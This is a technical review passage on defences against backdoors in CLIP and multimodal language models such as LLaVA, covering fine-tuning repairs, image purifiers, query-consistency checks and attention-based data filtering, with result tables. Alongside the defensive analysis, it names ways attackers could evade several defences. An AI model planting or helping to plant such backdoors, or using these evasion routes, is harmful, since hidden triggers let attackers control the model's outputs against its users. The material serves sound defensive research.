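All three teams found that BadCLIP survives almost intact. The attack optimises the trigger so that triggered images already resemble the target class in CLIP's vector space, and pairs those images with natural descriptions of the target. The model therefore needs to change little to learn the backdoor, so clean fine-tuning probably has little to undo. TrojVQA, the DualKey attack, survived much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment than in the other two. Their image encoder was a vision transformer, while the other teams used an older convolutional network, which may explain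 the gap.

CleanerCLIP, a successor to CleanCLIP that also trains on counterfactual examples, lowered BadCLIP's ASR to 1.61% in Liang and colleagues' tests. It did worse than CleanCLIP against BadNets, with an ASR of 38.77%, and BadCLIP++ still reached 96.32%. BadCLIP++ uses a small QR-code pattern and extra training losses that help the backdoor withstand fine-tuning, so the full attack requires control of the training.

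### Aligning image patches with knowledge elements

Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, work during training and do not need clean data. They start from the idea that an object has visible parts and properties, such as a dog's paws and fur, which they call knowledge elements. A trigger pasted at random places covers a paw in one image and grass in another, so it should not become associated with any one element. Their method has four steps:

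1. Ask a language model, Vicuna, to list 25 knowledge elements for each caption or object category, and keep the five that best match the image.
2. Train the image encoder so that its vectors for image patches match the elements of the image's own caption better than those of other captions.
3. Penalise the encoder when its attention to a patch is out of proportion to the patch's match with the elements. A patch that matches nothing should have little influence.
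4. Give each training pair a weight based on how well its image matches the elements, so that poorly matched pairs count for less in the image–text loss.

Ishmam and Thomas poisoned 0.01% of the training data. On COCO, they measured Hit@10, the share of triggered images with a target-class caption among their ten best matches. The BPP attack adds imperceptible noise.

| Training | Patch | BPP | WaNet |
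|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.43 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CleanCLIP | 17.89 | 55.19 | 23.73 |
| Patch–element matching | 21.90 | 50.12 | 88.38 |
| Attention penalty | 6.01 | 36.21 | 7.20 |
| Attention penalty and weighting | 1.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defence slightly reduced retrieval accuracy on clean data. For the patch attack on COCO, the correct caption was among the ten best matches for 79.46% of images, compared with 81.58% without the defence.

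The explanation based on patches fits a local trigger but not BPP or WaNet, which alter the whole image and leave no clean patches for the encoder to rely on. Against those attacks, the defence may depend mainly on the weighting. An image of a dog with the caption "boat" matches the elements of a boat badly, whatever the trigger looks like, so the pair should get a low weight. However, the printed formula takes the best match over all categories, not just the caption's own, so a clear picture of a dog would keep a high weight. If the weighting does work by detecting wrong captions, an attacker could avoid it by adding the trigger only to real pictures of boats.

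Some of the reported numbers cannot be right. For Anti-Backdoor Learning against the patch on Flickr30k, Ishmam and Thomas list 4.67% for Hit@1 and 2.21% for Hit@5, but Hit@5 can never be lower than Hit@1 because the five best matches include the best one. An error of this size is too small to affect the comparison between the defence and its baselines, but smaller differences deserve caution. Ishmam and Thomas expect the method to work less well on charts and abstract text, which have no clear knowledge elements.

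### Repelling the original features

Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT), which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, repairs a trained CLIP model using a few labelled images. It also compares two sets of features, but it gets them by running two versions of the encoder on the same image rather than by using two views of that image.

Zhang and colleagues first alter an image slightly, with noise, blur, colour changes, a flip or a trigger, and compute the cosine similarity between its features before and after. In the deeper layers, CLIP's features change much more than those of an image classifier trained only on ImageNet. They conclude that CLIP encodes many details irrelevant to the task, and that a trigger exploits this sensitivity. Comparing the two models' responses to the trigger proves little, because the ImageNet classifier was not trained on poisoned data.

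The repair freezes all of CLIP's weights and inserts 50 trainable vectors, called visual prompts, among the inputs of each of the image encoder's later layers. For each layer d that the prompts affect, let c_d be the feature vector that summarises the image with the prompts in place, and σ_d the same vector in the original backdoored encoder. The feature-repelling loss for one image is the average of cos(c_d, σ_d) over these layers. The total is

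L = L_CE + α·L_FR, with α = 2

where L_CE is the usual classification loss on the labelled images. Minimising L_FR pushes the features away from the original ones, while L_CE retains whatever helps to tell the classes apart. The trigger's feature helps with no clean image, so nothing protects it.

The prompts contain 0.34 million parameters, equal to 0.27% of CLIP's parameter count. Tuning them on 16 clean images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes took 45 minutes, compared with almost four hours for CleanCLIP.

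| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.69 | 0.05 | 63.04 | 62.76 |
| Blended | 98.52 | 0.02 | 62.64 | 62.36 |
| ISSBA | 60.01 | 0.01 | 61.72 | 61.92 |
| WaNet | 87.18 | 0.03 | 62.42 | 62.48 |
| TrojVQA | 99.75 | 0.11 | 62.81 | 62.63 |
| BadCLIP | 99.83 | 2.76 | 61.33 | 61.81 |

The paper's headline figure for BadCLIP is a reduction in ASR from 89.70% with CleanCLIP to 2.76% with RVPT. The reduction from the undefended model is larger. The repelling loss is clearly responsible for the reduction, because tuning the same kind of prompts without that loss left BadCLIP's ASR at 98.14%. The defence also does not need examples of the target class. When Zhang and colleagues removed all bananas from the tuning images, BadCLIP's ASR was 3.39%.

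Tuning preserves accuracy on ImageNet because the tuning images come from there, but reduces it on other kinds of picture. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the accuracy of the model attacked with BadNets fell from 31.47% to 16.52%. On artworks and cartoons of ImageNet objects, it fell from 67.11% to 58.39%. A model that keeps only what one task needs will be worse at others, which is a serious drawback for an encoder that people value for its generality.

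### Tuning the captions or choosing the clean data

Kong and colleagues leave CLIP's encoders unchanged and tune the captions. For each clean image, they search for a small disturbance that moves it towards the wrong class it most resembles, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. They then train a few vectors in each class's caption so that the disturbed image still matches its correct class. This can work because triggered images lie apart from real images of the target class, so the tuned captions can shift the boundary between them. With 16 clean images per class, the average attack success rate over seven attacks fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, while accuracy stayed at about 58.9%.

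In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) keep CleanCLIP's training but choose the clean pairs more carefully. They use the poisoned CLIP to list the objects in an image, then check the list with a segmentation model, which marks where each object is. If the list includes an umbrella that the segmentation model does not detect, they suspect a trigger and give the affected classes more weight in the fine-tuning data. On OpenAI's CLIP, the attack success rate fell from 94.60% to 13.87% and accuracy fell from 58.40% to 58.20%. With CleanCLIP, the attack success rate was 17.00% and accuracy was 57.00%. The curated dataset, which they describe as compact, contained 250,000 pairs, as many as CleanCLIP used.

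### What carries over to MLLMs

A backdoor in CLIP spreads to an MLLM built on it. Zhang and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 a backdoored CLIP encoder and had it caption COCO photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the caption named the target class.

| Image encoder | ASR | BLEU on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | not reported | 7.65 |
| Backdoored | 95.12 | 6.22 |
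| Repaired with CleanCLIP | 23.03 | 4.32 |
| Prompt tuning without the repelling loss | 81.21 | 4.64 |
| Repaired with RVPT | 0 | 4.51 |

This is the best evidence that repairing an encoder can protect a model that writes text. Zhang and colleagues also describe clean performance as preserved, but RVPT lowers the BLEU score by more than a quarter. Prompt tuning without the repelling loss lowers it almost as much, so the repulsion is not the main cause. One possible cause is that the adapter was trained on the original encoder's features and now receives different ones. Another is that captioning requires information that a classifier can ignore, such as how many dogs there are and what they are doing.

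The tuned captions in Kong and colleagues' method would not help LLaVA, because LLaVA takes only the image encoder from CLIP. Their method leaves that encoder unchanged, so a triggered image would produce the same visual tokens as before.

The two kinds of model also differ in their outputs. CLIP compares an image with a fixed set of captions, and a defence succeeds if the triggered image is closer to any caption other than the target. An MLLM writes free text, so there is no list of classes to tune or to use as labels. The attacker's target response may also be unrelated to the picture. If it is a refusal, Vicuna has no visible features to list for it, so Semantic Shield has nothing to match with the patches. BLIP-2 poses a further problem because its visual tokens do not correspond to separate patches. CleanCLIP's loss on augmented images transfers more easily because it requires neither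 classes nor captions.

The location of the backdoor matters most. Many developers freeze the image encoder when they fine-tune an MLLM, so an attacker who poisons that fine-tuning plants the backdoor in the adapter, as in TrojVLM, or in the language model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines a close parallel in CLIP, where attackers plant backdoors while tuning the text prompts. These backdoors change the text vectors but leave both encoders intact, so defences that look for a poisoned encoder miss them.

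A defender can often tell which case applies by comparing the MLLM's image encoder with the published original. If the weights are identical, fine-tuning did not add a backdoor to the encoder, although the original may already have had one. Repairing the encoder might still disrupt a backdoor in the adapter by changing the features that reach it, but it would disrupt ordinary captions in the same way.

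## Changing the input at test time: masking, regenerating and consistency checks

A defender who cannot retrain a model, or does not know which part of it holds the backdoor, can still alter the images and questions that users send, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Purification alters every incoming image to try to destroy any trigger, then passes the result to the model. A consistency check alters the query only to see how the answer changes, and rejects the query if the answer is suspiciously stable.

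Researchers designed most purifiers for image classifiers. On LLaVA-1.5, they usually leave the backdoor working, and several also worsen the model's answers to ordinary questions.

### Rotating, shrinking and blurring

Li, Zhai and colleagues found that flipping or moving a trigger often stopped it from working in small classifiers, and spatial transformation exploits this weakness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tried a strong version on MLLMs. It flips the image horizontally, shrinks it, pads it back to its original size and rotates it by a random angle of up to 126° in either direction. They call these changes semantics-preserving, but with angles drawn evenly from that range, 29% of images turn by more than 90°, and the flip alone changes the answer to any question about left and right.

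Their blur mixes the original image with a heavily blurred copy:

x′ = 0.3·x + 0.7·blur(x)

This leaves the sharp original, including the trigger, at 30% of its strength. The Blended attack works with a trigger mixed in at only 20%, so 30% may well be enough for a model to recognise a patch. The poor results of this blur are therefore weak evidence about how a blur that discards the sharp image completely would perform.

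### Dropping and shuffling patches

A vision transformer, such as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector. A defender can drop some squares or shuffle them before the encoder processes them. Dropping squares suits local triggers because it can remove the whole trigger. For global triggers, shuffling is a better fit because it scatters the pattern, but it doesn't disrupt a trigger that fits inside one square.

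Suppose a trigger fills four of LLaVA's 576 squares. If the defender drops each square with a probability of 50%, all four disappear in only 6% of cases. Raising the probability to 90% removes all four in 66% of cases, but leaves only about 58 squares. Those may be enough for a classifier to recognise a dog, but probably not for an MLLM to count dogs or read a sign. Shuffling the squares destroys the layout that such questions depend on.

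Dropping also has to happen early. When Zhang and colleagues removed a random 90% of the visual tokens partway through LLaVA's language model, the ASR stayed between 98% and 100% for three attacks. By that point, the encoder and earlier layers could already have spread the trigger's effect to other tokens.

### BDMAE: rebuilding the image to find the trigger

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, try to change only the part of the image that contains the trigger. Their method, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in the hidden parts of an image from the visible ones. It can rebuild a recognisable picture with three quarters of it hidden. It is unlikely to rebuild a hidden trigger, because nothing else in the picture predicts one. The method has five steps:

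1. Divide the image into 14 × 14 squares, hide a random 75% of them and let the autoencoder fill them in. Do this 25 times.
2. Give each square an image score, which is 1 minus the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original square and its rebuilt version.
3. Give each square a label score, which is the share of the 25 trials that both hid the square and changed the classifier's label.
4. Refine the scores over ten rounds. In each round, hide half of the most suspicious squares, favouring neighbours. If the label changes, raise the scores of the hidden squares and lower those of the other suspicious ones. If it does not, do the opposite.
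5. Average the two scores and replace the squares above a threshold with their rebuilt versions. The method blends the results for five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4.

The refinement matters because the trigger's label score can be not much higher than any other square's. Suppose the trigger fits in one square and the label changes exactly when that square is hidden. The trigger's score is then about 0.75. Any other square is hidden together with the trigger in about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of trials, so its score is about 0.56.

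On CIFAR-10, BDMAE with the larger of two autoencoders cut the ASR from 99.0% to 0.7%, while DiffPure, which adds noise to the whole image and then removes it, left it at about 16%. In Sun and colleagues' own results for 100 ImageNet classes, BDMAE lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.3% to 69.5%, so their claim that it does not compromise clean images holds for small images but not for these. They designed BDMAE for local triggers and suggest transforming the image first if the trigger may cover all of it.

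The label score does not work for free text, because two correct captions of the same photograph can differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the image score when they adapted BDMAE to MLLMs. According to Sun and colleagues, the image score is better at detecting large, complex triggers and the label score is better at detecting small ones, so the adapted version is weaker against small patches. The full method may perform better on MLLMs than the adapted version did, at least on questions with one-word answers, where labels can still be compared.

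### SampDetox and ZIP: regenerating the image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During its training, an image x with noise ε added up to step t becomes

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, and the network learns to reverse the process. A purifier can add enough noise to drown a trigger and then let the network clean the image. More noise hides more of the trigger, but it also hides more of the picture, and the network has to invent what is missing.

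SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image, up to diffusion step 20, to remove faint triggers. It then uses structural similarity to locate a visible trigger and adds stronger noise there, up to step 120. If the diffusion model follows the common schedule of 1,000 steps, ᾱ is about 0.994 at step 20, so the light noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. A trigger picture blended in at 20% can shift pixels by up to 0.4, and its shapes extend over many pixels, so the light noise should hardly hide it.

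ZIP (zero-shot image purification) removes information from the image by turning it grey and averaging the pixels within small blocks. A diffusion model then restores colour and detail, guided by what is left. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating all triggers the same way.

The block size suggests which triggers should survive. Zhang and colleagues used blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A 2 × 2 trigger fills one sixteenth of a block, so averaging nearly erases it. Their BadNets patch is 30 pixels wide, so at the same resolution it spans almost four blocks in each direction and leaves a clear square for the diffusion model to restore. *BadToken* (2025) reports this kind of failure on LLaVA, where ZIP weakened the backdoor but trigger patterns, especially patches, remained recoverable.

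*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) gives the image generator more guidance. Before blurring the image, it extracts a list of tags, such as "church" and "cloudy", and a set of detailed feature vectors, and uses both to steer the restoration. An ablation on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, shows the trade-off in every purifier between removing the trigger and preserving the image. With tags alone, the ASR for BadNets was 0.16% but clean accuracy was only 68.84%. With feature vectors alone, the ASR was 1.07% and clean accuracy was 83.21%. The vectors preserve more of the picture and, it seems, slightly more of the trigger. The team did not test SemPurify on an MLLM that writes text.

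### Attack success on LLaVA-1.5

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA's adapter on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The attacks trained the model to replace its answer with a fixed sentence, except for TrojVLM and VLOOD, which trained it to insert one into the answer. The table gives the ASR on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
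|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Blur | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.44 | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Spatial transformation | 82.81 | 97.66 | 100.00 | 92.58 | 89.84 | 93.36 |
| BDMAE | 88.28 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.22 | 80.86 | 86.33 |
| SampDetox | 94.53 | 98.83 | 98.05 | 95.31 | 98.44 | 99.61 |
| ZIP | 80.47 | 84.77 | 74.22 | 7.03 | 85.94 | 95.31 |

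ZIP's 7.03% against WaNet is the only real success, and it may depend on an unusual setting. Nguyen and Tran warped images with a 4 × 4 grid, which bends them smoothly. Zhang and colleagues used a 224 × 224 grid, which makes the shifts vary over very short distances. Averaging blocks of pixels erases these fine variations, so ZIP could do much worse against the smooth warp.

Every ASR in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 test images. Values around 85% would then have a margin of error of four or five points, so small differences are unreliable and the ranking of ZIP, spatial transformation and BDMAE against BadNets is uncertain.

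The purifiers did better on captions. For BadNets on COCO, the ASR fell to 31.25% with spatial transformation, 26.95% with BDMAE, 40.62% with SampDetox and 34.25% with ZIP. On Flickr8k, the same four methods left the ASR between 58% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors in MLLMs are largely insensitive to changes in pixels. This conclusion fits their VQAv2 results well, but not the drop from 99% to 27% with BDMAE on COCO.

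Results also vary between models. Against BadNets on VQAv2, ZIP left an ASR of 86.33% on the larger LLaVA-1.5 and 98.05% on Qwen2-VL, but only 28.26% on InstructBLIP, which is built on BLIP-2. This lower ASR came with a drop in InstructBLIP's clean score from 66.20 to 52.41.

### Damage to ordinary answers

The next table gives the same LLaVA models' scores on VQAv2 images without a trigger. Higher scores mean closer agreement with human answers.

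| Defence | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.89 | 67.06 | 65.49 | 68.10 |
| Blur | 58.98 | 41.02 | 61.46 | 27.47 |
| Spatial transformation | 56.51 | 55.08 | 9.38 | 12.24 |
| BDMAE | 29.30 | 26.82 | 36.46 | 5.73 |
| SampDetox | 61.59 | 64.97 | 60.81 | 63.02 |
| ZIP | 59.38 | 64.06 | 65.49 | 66.15 |

SampDetox and ZIP lower scores by at most about five points here. The collapses elsewhere in the table are too large for lost detail alone to explain, since a model that could not see the picture would still guess many yes-or-no questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined some of these collapses and found that the backdoored model often gave the target response to clean images, which means the purifier had triggered the backdoor.

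This may explain why BDMAE's clean score is lower under WaNet than under the other five attacks on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained their WaNet models without the extra random warps that stop a model from learning pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. BDMAE resizes the image and rebuilds parts of it, which could leave similar artefacts. A defender who purifies every image could then trigger the backdoor on images that no attacker has altered.

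Rong and colleagues also tested ZIP in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, poisoning 10% of the data and using a black square at the centre of the image as the trigger. These results are for LLaVA-1.5, with clean performance measured by CIDEr for Flickr30k and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, ZIP | ASR, no defence | ASR, ZIP |
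|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 91.72 | 79.97 | 97.32 | 66.48 |
| IconQA (abstract diagrams) | 80.51 | 77.60 | 87.85 | 67.97 |
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 71.03 | 36.88 | 82.80 | 6.60 |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 72.01 | 62.57 | 99.90 | 5.78 |

ZIP nearly removes the backdoor on Flickr30k but cuts the CIDEr score by almost half. In Zhang and colleagues' BadNets test on COCO, ZIP lowered CIDEr by only 7%, from 135.70 to 125.79, but left an ASR of 34.25%. The two teams may have run ZIP at different strengths.

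On InternVL2.5, the other model Rong and colleagues tested, ZIP again did far better on photographs and satellite images than on science questions and diagrams. This may be because a black square looks out of place in a photograph but could easily belong in a diagram, so the diffusion model is less likely to paint over it there.

### Why the purifiers do better on classifiers

The same four methods almost eliminate BadNets on a classifier. Yu and colleagues tested them on a ResNet-34, a convolutional network, using 256 × 256 pixel Imagenette images. Their spatial transformation only shrank and padded the image. The table compares the ASR they measured with Zhang and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5.

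| Defence | Classifier, Imagenette | LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial transformation | 1.07 | 31.25 | 82.81 |
| BDMAE | 1.64 | 26.95 | 88.28 |
| SampDetox | 0.96 | 40.62 | 94.53 |
| ZIP | 2.80 | 34.25 | 80.47 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to where the backdoor acts. They argue that in LLaVA the trigger works by drawing the model's attention away from the text of the question, not through low-level visual patterns. When they made the output tokens' attention to the image uniform, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger's pixels were intact. This shows that the backdoor needs the shift in attention, but the pixels still matter because the trigger can reach the language model only through them. A purifier that removed the trigger would also prevent the shift, so the remaining question is why a damaged trigger still works.

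The image encoder is a plausible explanation. The attackers trained only LLaVA's adapter, which receives features from a CLIP encoder already trained on a vast range of pictures. That encoder may well produce similar features for a sharp square and a blurred or tilted one. By contrast, a small classifier that learns the trigger from a few thousand nearly identical copies is unlikely to recognise a distorted version. Purifiers do work on CLIP when the trigger is easily disrupted. Yu and colleagues tested them against a version of BadCLIP that uses optimised, invisible noise. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, ZIP cut the ASR from 98.30% to 1.10%.

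The experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Zhang and colleagues used a patch 30 pixels wide, compared with 9 in the Imagenette tests, and poisoned half of the training examples rather than 5%. The high poisoning rate is not the whole explanation. Rong and colleagues used a rate of 10% in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity*, where they tested DiffPure, ZIP and SampDetox on two MLLMs, two datasets and two attacks, and the ASR stayed at or above 69% in all 24 combinations.

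Purifiers can also fail on classifiers when images are large, which averages over small images don't show. Against the Blended attack, SampDetox left an ASR of 0.72% on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixel images but 97.71% on Imagenette's larger ones. MLLMs take large images, so image size may explain some of the apparent difference between classifiers and MLLMs.

None of these causes explains the gap between captions and questions, since the model, patch and purifiers were the same for both. Running one purifier on a classifier and an MLLM with the same encoder, trigger and poisoning rate would separate several of the causes.

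### SRD: learning where to place a mask

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SRD*, use reinforcement learning to choose which parts of an image to mask. A deep Q-network estimates the reward that would follow from each possible placement, and then puts a red mask where the estimate is highest. It learns by trial and error. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

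r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward favours captions that are fluent and keep the intended meaning, because the attacker's text tends to disturb both. The perturbation is semantic in this sense only, as the masks themselves are plain red.

SRD resembles a purifier, but Xu and colleagues mask the fine-tuning images and then retrain the model. The defender therefore needs the training data and control of the training, and SRD does not protect a finished model. On OpenFlamingo, TrojVLM had an ASR of 3.6% after SRD and 3.8% with randomly placed masks, so nearly all the benefit came from masking and retraining rather than from learning where to put the masks. Fang and colleagues did not include a comparable control when testing their patch-based defence.

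### STRIP: blending images and measuring entropy

STRIP, the input check that blends other pictures over each incoming image, measures how confident the classifier remains. For N blends of one image, the score is the average entropy of the predictions, which stays low if a trigger keeps forcing the same answer:

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) · log pₙ(c)

where pₙ(c) is the probability of class c for the nth blend. To set the threshold, the defender computes H for images known to be clean and chooses how many of them it is acceptable to reject. If that share is 1%, the threshold is the value that 1% of the clean scores fall below, and the system rejects any new image that scores lower.

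This procedure requires a prediction over a fixed list of classes, but an MLLM produces a sequence of tokens. Averaging the entropy over a caption weakens the signal when the target is one inserted word. If nine words have an entropy of 1 and the target has 0.1, the average is 0.91, well within the normal variation between captions. Ordinary words such as "of" have low entropy whatever the image shows. Each query also requires N extra answers, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a model with billions of weights.

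### Trap on Text: changing the question

Rong and colleagues' probe, which they call Trap on Text, leaves the image alone and changes the question. If a visual trigger controls the answer, the wording of the question should hardly matter. The procedure is:

1. Generate an answer a to the image and the original question.
2. Replace every token of the question with a random token from the model's vocabulary, and generate a second answer ã to the same image.
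3. Check whether a and ã share a phrase of at least L tokens. If they do not, treat the query as clean.
4. If they do, compute the average entropy per token of each answer and take the difference, |H(a) − H(ã)|.
5. Reject the query if the difference is smaller than a threshold τ.

A string of random tokens raises the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, when the image is clean, but a triggered image still produces the same refusal with the same confidence. Rong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 on ScienceQA and IconQA with BadNets and Blended triggers. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from more than 91% to at most 0.30% in all eight combinations, and clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 points. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the ASR on ScienceQA was 4.77% for BadNets and 1.67% for Blended.

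These datasets make the phrase test unusually easy. In both, the correct response is the letter of an option, such as "B", while the target is a whole sentence, so a clean answer is too short to share a long phrase with anything. Captioning would be harder, because a model given an image and a meaningless prompt may describe the image, and two descriptions of the same image could easily share several words in a row. The entropy test would then have to prevent false alarms on its own. Rong and colleagues did not test the probe on captions.

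They also give no values for L or τ and do not explain how to choose them. They present needing no clean reference data as an advantage, but the natural way to set τ is to measure clean queries, as STRIP does. The method is also not fully black-box, because computing the entropy requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which a provider has but a customer who receives only text does not.

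Under Rong and colleagues' decision rule, the system rejects a query only if it fails both tests. Adding the entropy test can therefore reduce false alarms but cannot catch an attack that the phrase test missed, contrary to their claim that combining the tests catches a broader range of backdoors.

An attacker could exploit this by varying the target's wording. Rong and colleagues tested this with paraphrased refusals, and the probe still lowered the ASR for BadNets from 97.67% to 3.78%. This may be because the refusals shared enough words, or because the model produced the same one both times.

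The other adaptive attack adds the word "banana" to the question and is designed to require both the word and the visual trigger. Randomising the question removes the word, so the second answer should be normal and the probe should miss the attack. However, the ASR still fell from 32.02% to 4.46% for BadNets, probably because the image alone was often enough to activate the backdoor, which means the attack did not really need both keys. The attack was also weak before the defence was applied. A well-trained DualKey backdoor would be a much harder test.

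### Cost per query

A purifier has to process every image because the defender does not know which ones carry a trigger. Yu and colleagues timed several purifiers on 256 × 256 pixel images using one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The last column converts these times into the number of A100s needed to purify a million images a day.

| Method | Seconds per image | Processors for a million images a day |
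|---|---|---|
| Shrinking and padding | 0.0047 | 0.05 |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5.9 |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 12.1 |
| SampDetox | 12.21 | 141 |

SampDetox is the slowest of these and also one of the least effective on LLaVA-1.5. BDMAE's time was measured on a classifier, where checking the label takes almost no time. On an MLLM, the full method would need 25 extra answers per query for the label score alone, and more for the refinement.

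Trap on Text needs no image generator but requires a second answer to every query, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run the model. A provider could stop the second answer after a few dozen tokens, since a fixed refusal would already have appeared by then. This would not work against an attack that inserts its target late in a long description.

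## Finding triggers through attention to image patches

A defender who can read a model's internal computations can use them to look for the trigger, instead of altering every image in the hope of destroying it. Defenders usually examine attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Three defences for MLLMs rely on attention. BYE removes suspicious examples from the training data, while CleanSight and PurMM block suspicious visual tokens during use.

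The idea comes from text models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes "attention focus drifting" in backdoored BERT models, in which some parts of the network attend to the trigger word regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

### Attention from the answer to the image

In each layer of the language model, every token has a vector. To update token i, the layer computes a query vector Qᵢ from it and compares this with a key vector Kⱼ from each token j up to and including i. The attention weight is

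αᵢⱼ = exp(Qᵢ·Kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(Qᵢ·Kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for token i sum to 1, and the layer mixes information from the other tokens into token i in these proportions. It does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, and each of these parallel units is called a head. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

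LLaVA's input consists of system tokens (fixed instructions and formatting), 576 visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question. When the model is about to write its first word, it divides its attention among all of these. The visual tokens follow a 24 × 24 grid, so the attention weights on them form a map of the image. A trigger can change how attention spreads within the image, which BYE measures, or how much of the total attention goes to the image, which CleanSight measures.

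### BYE: filtering the training data by entropy

Rong and colleagues plotted these maps for a backdoored LLaVA. On clean images, attention covered the objects that mattered to the question. On triggered images, it moved to the trigger in some layers and largely ignored everything else, which they call attention collapse. Their filter, BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), uses this to find poisoned examples:

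1. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run it on every training example. In each layer, record the attention from the first answer position to the visual tokens and average it over the heads.
3. Compute the entropy of each of these maps.
4. For each layer, fit two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples, and keep the layer only if the curves lie far apart.
5. Average each example's entropy over the layers kept, fit two curves again and discard the examples in the lower group.
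6. Fine-tune the model again on the remaining data.

The entropy formula is the same as for the entropy floor, applied here to the weights aₜ on the visual tokens:

H = −Σₜ aₜ·log aₜ

Rong and colleagues' central black square touches four of the 576 tokens in a square image.

| Attention over 576 tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 6.36 |
| 80% on four tokens, the rest spread evenly | 2.88 |
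| All on four tokens | 1.39 |

These values assume that the weights on the image sum to 1. Rong and colleagues describe the distribution as normalised, but their formula uses the raw weights, which sum to less than 1 because text tokens receive some of the attention. Their code probably normalises the weights. One of their baselines flags examples with an entropy below 4.5, and the entropy of the raw weights could exceed 4.5 only if at least two thirds of all attention went to the image.

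To decide which layers to keep, BYE measures how far apart the two curves are, relative to their widths:

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are their means and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The layer must score at least 2.0. If the means are 5.5 and 3.0 and the standard deviations 0.4 and 0.6, the separation is 3.5 and the layer qualifies. With both standard deviations at 1.0, it is 1.8 and the layer does not.

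Any threshold from 1.0 to 2.5 worked well on ScienceQA. With no threshold, fewer than half of the discarded examples were poisoned. At 3.0, no layer qualified, so the filter could not run. Fitting two curves always produces two groups, so on a clean dataset only the threshold stops BYE from discarding good examples.

### What BYE caught and what remained

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset. In the table, precision is the share of discarded examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that BYE discarded.

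| Model and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean before | Clean after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 97.32 | 0.05 | 91.72 | 89.64 | 98.82 | 94.69 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 87.85 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 83.39 | 99.87 | 86.40 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 82.80 | 1.40 | 71.03 | 70.62 | 95.82 | 80.30 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.90 | 0.00 | 72.01 | 72.81 | 99.80 | 99.40 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.12 | 8.97 | 91.47 | 92.07 | 92.40 | 97.91 |
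| InternVL, IconQA | 92.13 | 6.87 | 89.96 | 89.98 | 98.91 | 91.00 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 76.60 | 12.40 | 48.55 | 47.17 | 95.74 | 82.00 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.76 | 7.18 | 65.21 | 66.09 | 99.11 | 99.80 |

On LLaVA, the filter almost eliminates the attack even though it misses some poisoned examples. On IconQA, it missed about 136 of 1,000, too few to plant the backdoor again.

BYE hardly reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The largest drop is 2.08 points, for LLaVA on ScienceQA, where BYE discarded about seven clean examples out of some 5,600. That is too few to explain the drop, and accuracy on IconQA rose by 2.88 points, so both changes probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

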